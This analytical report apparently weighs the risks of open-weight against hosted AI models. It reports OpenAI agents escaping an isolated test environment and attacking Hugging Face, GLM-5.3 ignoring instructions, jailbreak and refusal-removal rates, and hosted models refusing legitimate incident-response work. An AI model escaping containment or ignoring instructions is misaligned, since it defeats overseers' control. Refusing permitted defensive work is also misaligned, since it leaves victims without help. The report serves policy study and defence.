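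Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, an advantage that the victims of most weapons do not have. But a fix protects only the people who install it. Zhang argues that attackers need only one flaw while defenders have to guard against all of them, and cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards thinking AI would favour attackers in the short term.

The main uncertainty is how success in these tests relates to actual harm. None of the tests compared human attackers who had an open model with attackers who had only other tools, which is the comparison needed to measure marginal risk. The tests support the first premise fairly strongly and the fourth partly. Open models can now carry out much of an attack, and they refuse less often than hosted models of similar skill.

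### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Companies began arguing about this publicly when Z.AI announced its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026. Z.AI had trained the model to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI judged it capable enough at hacking to hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, and let selected security partners use it in the meantime. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

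Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's view of the release on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. They concluded that the release had significantly increased what malicious actors could do, though they acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

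The 64% to 100% figure is a poor measure of marginal risk, because GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had already helped with attack code when asked, and anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 can try to remove its refusals altogether. The new risk comes from GLM-5.3's greater skill, which other testers confirmed. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security firm Irregular had it attempt 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

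At the launch, before Anthropic's report, Z.AI argued that open-source programmers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. It said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks while still helping with legitimate ones, such as fixing bugs. Baptista and Chen also report that critics say such safeguards are harder to enforce once people can download and alter the model. The critics are right about the screening and monitoring, because somebody has to run those systems alongside the model. Only the trained refusals come with the weights, and a user can remove them.

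An incident in July supports Z.AI's point about defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company first tried to analyse the malicious code with commercial American models. The models refused some of the work because of their safety restrictions, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model, according to Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to researchers who study defence, but academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. A framework that counts only harm would miss the benefit to defenders. If an open model enabled three more break-ins but helped defenders prevent five, its release would reduce the total.

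Nearly everyone in the dispute has money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and GLM models compete with them at lower prices. OpenAI has the same interest, and its president, Greg Brockman, also warned about open models with strong hacking skills three days after the launch, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. On the other side, Z.AI is known mainly for its open models, and CAISI reports that the company's market value rose from $7 billion in January to about $65 billion in July. Nvidia sells the chips needed to run open models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more American ones, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026).

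The government institutes have no models to sell, though CAISI belongs to a government competing with China. Their results support part of each side's case. As Anthropic says, open models are getting better at attacks, and their safeguards do little to prevent their use for this purpose. But the open models the institutes tested in July were still well behind the best closed models.

### Biological weapons

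Among biological threats, developers worry most that a small group without the right training could make and release a dangerous pathogen. Such an attack would be far rarer than a cyberattack but could kill many more people, so even a small added risk would matter.

Such a group can already consult textbooks, scientific papers, search engines and hosted chatbots. Much of what stops it is the need for materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. Some companies that make DNA to order also check who is buying it and what the sequence could do. A model that supplies only information does not remove these obstacles, but one that can work out why an experiment failed could partly replace an experienced colleague. Evaluators therefore test for that ability in particular.

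By 2025, open models were close to the best closed ones on such a test. Zhang reports that the larger version of gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below o3 on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Leading Chinese open models did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. These scores weaken the fourth premise for gpt-oss, because attackers who wanted this help could already get it from another developer's open model. They also show how a series of releases can add a lot together, even when each adds almost nothing to the one before.

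CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models it tested, and in more detail, but answered fewer than other Chinese models. The test measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct. The results are therefore better evidence about GLM-5.2's safeguards than about how much it would help a terrorist.

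A trial with people comes closer to measuring that help. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks like those involved in producing a virus, either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports no significant difference in how many completed the core series of tasks: 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit. The models it tested are also now more than a year old.

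Defenders would find it harder to adapt to biological attacks than to cyberattacks. A software company can fix a flaw in days, but developing a vaccine and giving it to a whole population takes months or years. Better checks on DNA orders would help against any attacker who needs to buy DNA, whichever model they used.

The uncertainty is also larger. In February 2026, Zhang recounts, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately well-funded state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that existing tests might soon be unable to give clear answers. Failing to rule this out does not show that the model would help. Anthropic could keep filters around Opus 4.6 while it remained unsure and tighten them later, whereas the developer of an equally capable open model would have to decide before release.

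The marginal risk from open models is therefore better established for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. For biology, the argument for caution rests mostly on how bad the worst case would be, and on developers being unable to withdraw a released model if they have misjudged the risk.

### Misuse of hosted models

Attackers can sometimes get the same help from a closed model, which weakens the fourth premise. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. A few months earlier, the company had described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment.

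Determined testers get past hosted safeguards too. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had done so with every system it tested. For biological misuse, its experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards and more than seven hours to get past those of another model released six months later. Hosted safeguards can therefore improve greatly even if experts can still get past them, and seven hours of expert work would deter many people who lack the institute's skill.

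These cases lower the estimate of how much risk open models add, but not to zero. Anthropic noticed both campaigns, closed the accounts, and could use what it learned to catch later ones. If the attackers had used a private copy of an open model, no AI company would have known. An attack that gets past a hosted model's safeguards also stops working once the company fixes the weakness, whereas an open model altered to remove its safeguards keeps working.

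Attackers also have to run the open model somewhere. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at the simulated network attack would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. But an attacker who pays Z.AI to run GLM-5.2 gives the company a chance to notice the misuse. Running a private copy is safer for the attacker but much more expensive. For example, Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 processors, which would cost about $4,600 a day if each rents for $3 an hour.

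This expense would exclude most lone amateurs, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concludes that misuse of the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. But a successful ransomware gang or a state could easily afford it. This protection is also temporary, because developers keep making smaller models that can do what only large ones could before.

### What a lag of months implies

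Open models trail closed ones by so little that keeping an ability on a company's servers mostly delays its spread. AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open models were four to seven months behind on cyber ability, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test one skill, where GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from the simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 only did about as well as a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network comparison weaker because there are fewer networks than tasks, and it warns against applying either figure to other fields.

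Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates a gap of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. The research group Epoch AI, which published Barry's analysis, found that the gap in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026. These estimates use different tests and models, so they do not show whether the gap is still narrowing.

A delay is still useful if people use the time well. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and let only trusted defenders use it. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3, which arrived less than five months after the announcement, to be such a model.

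Barry's estimate suggests that the head start was longer. If GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in August, it matched the best closed models of January or February, which came out before Mythos Preview. Epoch AI calculated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability when it came out. Both views could be correct, since GLM-5.3 might be able to build a complete attack, as Mythos Preview can, but succeed much less often.

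A developer that withholds its model's weights delays attackers only until somebody else releases an equally good open model. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and Moonshot planned to release the weights of Kimi K3, which did better on the same cyber tests, by 27 July. If Z.AI had withheld GLM-5.2, attackers would have waited about six weeks for a better open model.

Six weeks helps somewhat against cyberattacks, because software companies can fix many flaws in that time, but it helps very little against biological weapons, because few of the relevant defences improve that quickly.

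Some defenders of open models conclude that restricting American developers would be pointless. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that malicious actors elsewhere would get comparable models anyway. Hedlin argues that an American ban would make matters worse by leaving the market to Chinese models with weaker safeguards. This is a good argument against one country acting alone while others are ahead in open models. It is weaker for the developer of the best open model, whose release determines when attackers get a new ability. It would also fail if the leading developers in both countries agreed to wait, because no equivalent model would appear in the meantime.

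### Loss of control

Misuse requires a person with bad intentions, whereas loss of control means that an AI system itself acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, for example by copying itself to other machines. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* leaves out loss of control because it found "no substantial evidence" that open release makes this risk worse than closed release does, but says the risk will be added if such evidence appears.

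Z.AI co-wrote the framework and benefits from this conclusion, but the most prominent recent example supports it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which had kept their weights private and was testing them on systems it controlled.

The lack of evidence of loss-of-control incidents is only weak reassurance, because people who run open models privately do not have to report them. There are also reasons to expect some added risk. Unlike a closed model, an open model would not have to steal its own weights to run elsewhere, because they are already available to download. The developer of a closed model can also shut down every official copy at once. AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3, an open model, repeatedly ignored instructions in some of Irregular's tests. But none of this shows that open models have caused more loss-of-control incidents, so loss of control is currently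 a weaker argument against open release than cyberattacks are.

### Misuse through vetted remote execution

A host that runs researchers' code on a private model knows who they are and can choose how many to admit. If a million people download an open model and one in 100,000 wants to use it for serious harm, there are ten dangerous users. A host that admitted 100 researchers would have that many only if one in ten were dangerous, and even mild vetting should keep the proportion lower than that.

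But each researcher might be able to do more harm than the average downloader. Evaluators often need a model that is stronger than any open one, and sometimes a version without refusals. In the ratings that Hurel and colleagues compiled for RUSI, even the ability to send queries carries a high risk of helping someone bypass safeguards. Outsiders could also steal a researcher's login, which vetting the researcher doesn't prevent.

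An enclave that tightly controls outgoing data would limit cyberattacks more than biological misuse. An AI agent attacking a company needs to exchange messages with the company's network, and the enclave would prevent that. A researcher could still have the model write attack code, take the code out in a report and use it elsewhere, but would lose the model's help if the attack ran into trouble. Biological misuse needs no connection to a target, and a few pages of good laboratory advice would fit easily under any practical limit on the size of a report.

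Double-blind tests make misuse harder to police. If somebody in the Gemini pilot had asked for help with a weapon, Google DeepMind could not have noticed. The risk was small with two known institutions, but a host serving hundreds of evaluators would have more reason to let only scores leave the enclave.

Remote execution on models that are already public, such as those at NDIF, adds hardly any risk of misuse, because anyone refused access could download the same weights. For private models, the added risk depends mainly on how well the host vets people and what it lets them take away. This risk should be far smaller than the risk of publishing the same model, because the host can reject applicants or end a researcher's access, and a researcher who misuses the model doesn't keep a copy of it.

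## What control does a developer keep, and who bears the cost?

A developer that hosts its model can change the terms after people start using it, whereas publishing the weights is mostly irreversible. The host's control helps against misuse, but it also burdens honest users. In the summer of 2026, hosted models refused to help a company investigate a break-in, and a government order took two of the strongest hosted models offline for more than two weeks.

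### What happens to each lever

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what the developer of a hosted model can do after release: monitor use, limit how fast people use the model, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Once somebody downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these controls over that copy. Pricing is another control, since a host can charge some users more or give researchers free access.

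| Lever | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The host can scan requests and keep records | The developer sees nothing on private machines |
| Rate limits | The host caps each account | Only the user's hardware sets a limit |
| Bans | The host closes the account | The copy keeps working, and its owner can pass it on |
| Patches | The host updates the model or its filters for everyone | The developer can publish a new version, but users may keep the old one |
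| Withdrawal | The host switches the model off | The developer can only stop offering new downloads |
| Pricing | The host sets the price | Anyone with the hardware can run the model at cost |

In a case from June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Every user got the new classifier at once. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, anyone who preferred the old version could have kept it. But the new classifier also blocks more of customers' harmless requests during ordinary programming.

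Letting people download a model also makes the developer's own safety tests less useful. Toh and Jain point out that people keep altering a published model and uploading versions the developer never tested.

### Licences and watermarks

A licence replaces technical control with a legal promise. To enforce it, the developer has to discover the breach, identify who is responsible, and find a court that can stop them. *Beyond the Binary* reports that Meta's open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited. If the allegation is true, the licence did not prevent the use, and Meta had no realistic way to make a foreign military delete its copies. A licence is more useful against a company that has assets and customers in a country where the developer can sue.

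A watermark is a hidden pattern that shows which model produced a text. For example, a model's software could secretly mark half of all tokens as favoured and choose them slightly more often. In 400 tokens of ordinary text, 200 would be favoured, give or take 10. If a text had 240, it would almost certainly have come from the watermarked model.

A developer can watermark a hosted model's text because the developer's software chooses the tokens, but someone who downloads the model uses their own software and can leave the watermark out. A developer could train the model itself to favour certain tokens, but further training could weaken that tendency, much as it weakens refusals. A watermark also helps only if someone outside sees the text. In the Meta case, it might have helped confirm the allegation if documents had leaked, but it could not have stopped anyone from using the model on a closed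 military network.

A developer has a better chance of stopping such users if it hosts the model itself. Anthropic did not need to go to court to close the accounts of the suspected Chinese state hackers who used Claude, although the hackers had already broken into a few organisations by then.

### How well developers guard their weights

A developer that hosts its model controls how the model is used only while nobody else has the weights. If someone steals them, the developer can't monitor or ban users of the stolen copy, just as it can't with a downloaded one. Theft could even be worse than open release, because a criminal or a foreign state would have the model while researchers and defenders would not.

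The best recent evidence on security inside a leading laboratory comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) describes the agents' test environment as highly isolated. Its only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service, gained further privileges, and moved through OpenAI's research environment until they reached a machine with internet access.

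OpenAI says its own security team discovered the activity. But *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites Reuters' reporting that OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible until after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The attack had run from 9 to 13 July. A thief could copy a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B (810 gigabytes) in 18 hours, even over a connection of 100 megabits per second, a hundredth of the speed in the earlier example.

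This incident is only indirect evidence about theft. The agents started inside OpenAI's network, whereas an outside thief would first have to break in, and OpenAI's statement does not report that the agents took any weights. But the incident does show that a skilled intruder could cross internal barriers the company had considered strong. Afterwards, OpenAI encrypted the unreleased model involved and cut off researchers' access to it.

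Criminals are already interested in trained models. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the security company Sysdig found a new version of the ransomware Jadepuffer that targets models on corporate networks. Models attract extortionists because they are expensive to train and their owners may have no backup. But extortionists do not need a usable copy, so this is better evidence of interest than of successful theft.

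### When hosted models refused to help a victim

The attack on Hugging Face also tested how hosted safeguards affect defenders. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder first used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws in the software that processes uploaded data, which let it run its own code on one of the company's machines. It then collected passwords and other credentials and spread to several groups of servers over a weekend.

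Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the break-in. The responders then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours, when it would usually take days.

The responders first tried leading hosted models, which Forlini later identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. To analyse the attack, they had to submit large amounts of real attack code and commands. The providers' safeguards blocked a large part of this work because, in Hugging Face's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The responders therefore switched to running the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from going to another company.

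Safeguards did not slow the attackers in this way, because OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals and left off its usual filters to measure their full hacking ability. Both OpenAI and the developer whose safeguards slowed the victim keep their models closed.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on open models, so he has an interest in this argument. Hugging Face was more cautious in its disclosure. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but added, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, went further than Delangue and argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform freely. One incident cannot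 support that conclusion, because it shows how the safeguards hindered this victim but not how many attacks they prevent elsewhere.

Other defenders had the same problem as Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many were seeing high refusal rates across the leading models. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* points out that after each refusal, an analyst has to go back to doing the work by hand when every hour matters.

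### Vetted access for defenders

OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cybersecurity, though its models had carried out the attack and were not the ones that had refused. In August it expanded Daybreak, a programme for approved defenders. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, including incident response, and Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for cybersecurity.

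Anthropic also widened its own scheme about a month after the attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) does not mention Hugging Face, but it announced more access for vetted defenders and a way for customers to receive the model's results without using the model directly. For example, a customer can have Claude Mythos 5 scan its software and suggest repairs, but cannot ask it to write an attack. This reduces misuse in much the same way as controlling what leaves an enclave, and has the same drawback, since a defender with an unusual problem needs more than a list of repairs.

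Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms for direct use, which since October have had three tiers.

| Tier | Who may apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

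Defense Access covers incident response and malware analysis, the work Hugging Face needed. A company approved in advance might therefore avoid most of the trouble Hugging Face had, although Anthropic warns that even approved users may meet some refusals. A company that applied during an attack could lose two days, and the attack on Hugging Face lasted only about five. Vetted access and a downloaded model both work best for defenders who have prepared.

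Vetting also burdens users. Individuals must show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic normally keeps users' data to look for misuse, which would be a problem for a company whose logs contain stolen passwords. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a plan to address this by combining automated monitoring with no data retention. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

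In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer complains that Claude found a simple security flaw in their own product, then was blocked while working on it. The engineer objected to handing over a passport and waiting for permission to protect a service they were responsible for. Anthropic says ordinary programmers do not need the programme to review code or fix known flaws. This is one person's experience, but it is consistent with Anthropic's admission that it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless.

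Academic researchers who study attacks may find the scheme even harder to use. Individuals can get only Defense Access, but developing new attacks requires Red Team Access. Anthropic describes the applicants for that tier as organisations' own red teams, testing firms and government teams, and does not mention university groups.

### A government order takes two models offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use and Mythos 5 went only to selected defenders. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

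Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Independent reports support the main facts. Kahn (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used its export-control powers. A US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg, whose article *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

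The government acted after learning of the report by the Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. If these tests are right, the technique added almost no risk beyond what other models already posed. The tests are Anthropic's own, but the US government's testers at CAISI agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

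The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Christopher Padilla, a former head of US export controls, welcomed the outcome but warned of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" (Paubox, *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*). The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

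The order shows that safety researchers can lose access to a hosted model even when its developer cooperates. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but the order made no exception for foreign testers. Remote execution would not have preserved their access, because an enclave can hide a test from the host but cannot keep the host's model running. A downloaded copy would have kept working, but this also means that a government could not have recalled an open model if the danger had been real.

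### Concentrated power and irreversible release

These two cases support a broader argument for openness. Businesses, scientists and governments increasingly depend on AI models, and a few companies host the best ones. Those companies, or the governments with authority over them, can refuse or withdraw service. People who hold copies of a good model are less exposed to such decisions. Toh and Jain oppose publishing the most capable models, but they accept that open weights reduce dependence on a few providers and spread economic benefits beyond established firms.

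Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that if the United States had banned Chinese open models, Hugging Face would have had only the American models that refused to help. Sherman accepts that Chinese models could contain hidden weaknesses, but argues that policymakers should also consider what would be lost without them.

Open weights distribute power less evenly than it may seem. Only well-equipped organisations can run the largest models, and the developer still decides whether to release the next model's weights. A company that relies on an open model therefore has no guarantee that the next version will be open.

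The main reply is that a developer who publishes a model also decides for everyone. When Z.AI released GLM-5.3, it did not ask the hospitals that criminals might use the model to attack, and no later government can reverse the release. Waiting would keep the choice open, but defenders of openness can answer that a company could meanwhile gain so much money and influence that nobody could easily make it share control.

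The dispute therefore depends on which mistake would be harder to correct. A dangerous release is permanent, whereas legislatures and courts can act against an overly powerful company as long as they remain stronger than it is. People also do not need the best model to avoid depending on a host. GLM-5.2 was well behind the best closed models in CAISI's hacking tests, yet it could analyse the attack on Hugging Face. Concern about concentrated power is therefore a stronger argument for keeping some capable models open than for publishing every new one immediately.

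### Splitting control among keyholders

OpenMined's *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate*, written for a US government consultation under the Biden administration, suggests putting a model in an enclave that several parties control together. Decisions about its use would then not be left to either a single company or everyone who downloads it. In one example, a company, a national regulator and an ethics committee each judge a proposed use, and the model runs only if at least two approve.

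OpenMined does not specify how the enclave would enforce the vote. The simplest way would be for its software to check the parties' digital signatures. Another is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key that decrypts the weights is 7. Somebody picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. The developer receives the point (1, 10), the regulator receives (2, 13), and the ethics board receives (3, 16).

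Any two points determine the line, so they show that it starts at 7. One point gives no information about where the line starts, because a line through it could start anywhere. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around, but the principle is the same. Each keyholder would check the enclave's attestation before sending its share. With two shares, the enclave could rebuild the key, run the approved program, and then delete the key.

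Any two of the developer, regulator and ethics board can admit or exclude a user, even if the third objects. Suppose a university team wants to test whether the model deceives its users. The developer refuses because it fears bad publicity, but the regulator and ethics board approve, so the test runs. The developer and regulator could also let an army use the model over the ethics board's objection.

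The threshold matters as much as the number of keyholders. Suppose each keyholder wrongly approves 10% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 20% of useful ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Approvals needed | Harmful requests that get through | Useful requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's alone | 10% | 20% |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 10.4% |
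| All three | 0.1% | 48.8% |

Requiring two approvals gives lower error rates of both kinds than leaving the decision to the developer. But this advantage disappears if the developer appoints the ethics board and the board always votes with the developer. The two can then approve anything, and the regulator can approve nothing without them, so the error rates return to 10% and 20%. A government that appointed both the regulator and the board would gain the same power.

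OpenMined leaves the choice of keyholders to policymakers. Toh and Jain consider the similar question of who should classify models by risk, and recommend independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes. But such an institute depends on a government for its budget and leadership. Keyholders from several countries would be harder for one government to control, but they would also take longer to agree.

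OpenMined also imagines a much larger group, perhaps millions of citizens, any two of whom could approve a use. It argues that the model would then feel almost open. The model would also be almost as easy to misuse as an open one, because any two malicious citizens could approve each other's requests.

Whoever rents an enclave can shut it down, and so can the cloud company that owns the building, so either can block a use that all three keyholders voted to approve. Running copies in several data centres would prevent one host from doing this, but would give thieves more places to attack. The keyholders might also need a way to stop a use they had approved by mistake, such as making every approval expire after a day.

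A government could override the arrangement by law. In June 2026, a regulator outvoted by the other two keyholders could still have ordered the developer to withhold its share and the cloud company to shut down the machine. Some US lawmakers want this kind of power to be dependable. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, citing the breach as an example. The bill would require large developers to have the technical ability to throttle their systems.

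The most serious weakness of shared control is that the developer made the model and probably has another copy, which it could run however it liked. An enclave can prove what it contains, but not that no copy exists elsewhere. To bind the developer, a law would have to require it to delete or surrender its copies, and inspectors would have to check that it had. Alternatively, the developer could train the model inside jointly controlled enclaves from the start, so that it never held the complete key. Even then, it could use the same data and code to train a similar model.

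Shared control would still be useful to researchers even if the developer kept another copy. The regulator and ethics board could admit an evaluator whom the developer wanted to exclude, as long as the enclave stayed on. No such system exists yet, but OpenMined expected that the complete design could be in production use in two to three years with enough investment.

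## Can a model be open to researchers and still hard to misuse?

A developer that wants the benefits of open weights with less of the risk can change the model before publishing it, open access in stages, or control who holds a copy. Leaving dangerous material out of training has held up best so far, but it works much better for specialised knowledge such as virology than for hacking, which builds on ordinary programming skill. Opening access in stages gives defenders time to prepare. Lending or encrypting the weights lets the developer keep some control until a copy leaks.

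### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals and expose the knowledge behind them, because that knowledge is still in the weights. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to teach it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest, and then tried to teach them what had been removed. The models were still resistant to relearning it after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about biological threats, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that studies of this kind have found no loss of ability on unrelated tasks.

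The computing for such an attack is cheap. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so training on 300 million tokens would take one H100 about nine hours and cost less than $30 at $3 an hour. Collecting the text is harder, since 300 million tokens would fill about 2,500 books. The result is therefore good evidence that filtering would stop an amateur with a small collection of papers, but weaker evidence that it would stop a state laboratory.

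Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information in a paper that an attacker pastes into the prompt, or information it finds through a search tool that the attacker connects. It protects more against people who don't know what to look for than against those who already have the papers and want help understanding them.

Results in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggest that how a developer filters training data matters a good deal. The paper used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It compared unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, with three ways of filtering. The table shows how much medical text an attacker needed to restore the knowledge in models with 1.8 billion weights.

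| Method | Text needed, compared with unlearning |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 1 |
| Leaving out whole medical documents | 1.5 times |
| Letting the model read medical tokens but not learn to predict them | 3 times |
| Leaving out only the medical tokens | 13 times |

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on filtered text while repeatedly adjusting its weights to make it worse at predicting medical text. A model with a billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

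These models are far smaller than the 744-billion-weight GLM-5.1, and nobody has publicly attacked a filtered model of that size. Evo 2, an open model of genomes, gives some reason for caution. Its developers left certain viral genomes out of its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that other researchers then fine-tuned Evo 2 on such genomes and improved some of its potentially harmful abilities. Without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, they could not tell how much protection the filtering still gave.

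Filtering would not have prevented the hacking skill of GLM-5.3, the Chinese open model that caused a dispute in August. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that Z.AI used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from later training. Its score on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on the Chrome browser, still rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Z.AI had trained the model to find flaws, but its ability to exploit them grew "faster than we expected". Z.AI could have left out the flaw-finding tasks, but the model would then have lacked the skill that defenders wanted.

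Researchers who download a filtered model can study and modify it as freely as any other open-weight model, but they cannot use it to learn how a model handles dangerous biological knowledge, because it has little of that knowledge. That research would require an unfiltered version, which the developer could offer to vetted researchers by remote execution.

### Training that resists tampering

Other developers leave dangerous knowledge in the model and try to make its refusals harder to remove. A typical method simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights until the refusals survive. Inventors of these defences often report that the refusals withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other people attacked them.

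Hossain and colleagues then ran a larger test. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, five of which had published defences, and searched 40 settings for each attack on each model. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge, since a broken model is little use to an attacker. Every model lost its safeguards to at least one attack.

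Unlearning has worked no better. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that researchers have undone the effects of leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples, which suggests that the methods hide knowledge rather than remove it.

TamperBench's main experiments concern refusals, so they are not evidence against filtering. But they are a reason for outside researchers to test more attacks on filtered models too, because the 10,000-step result comes from the team that built the filter.

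### Keeping risky knowledge in a separate part

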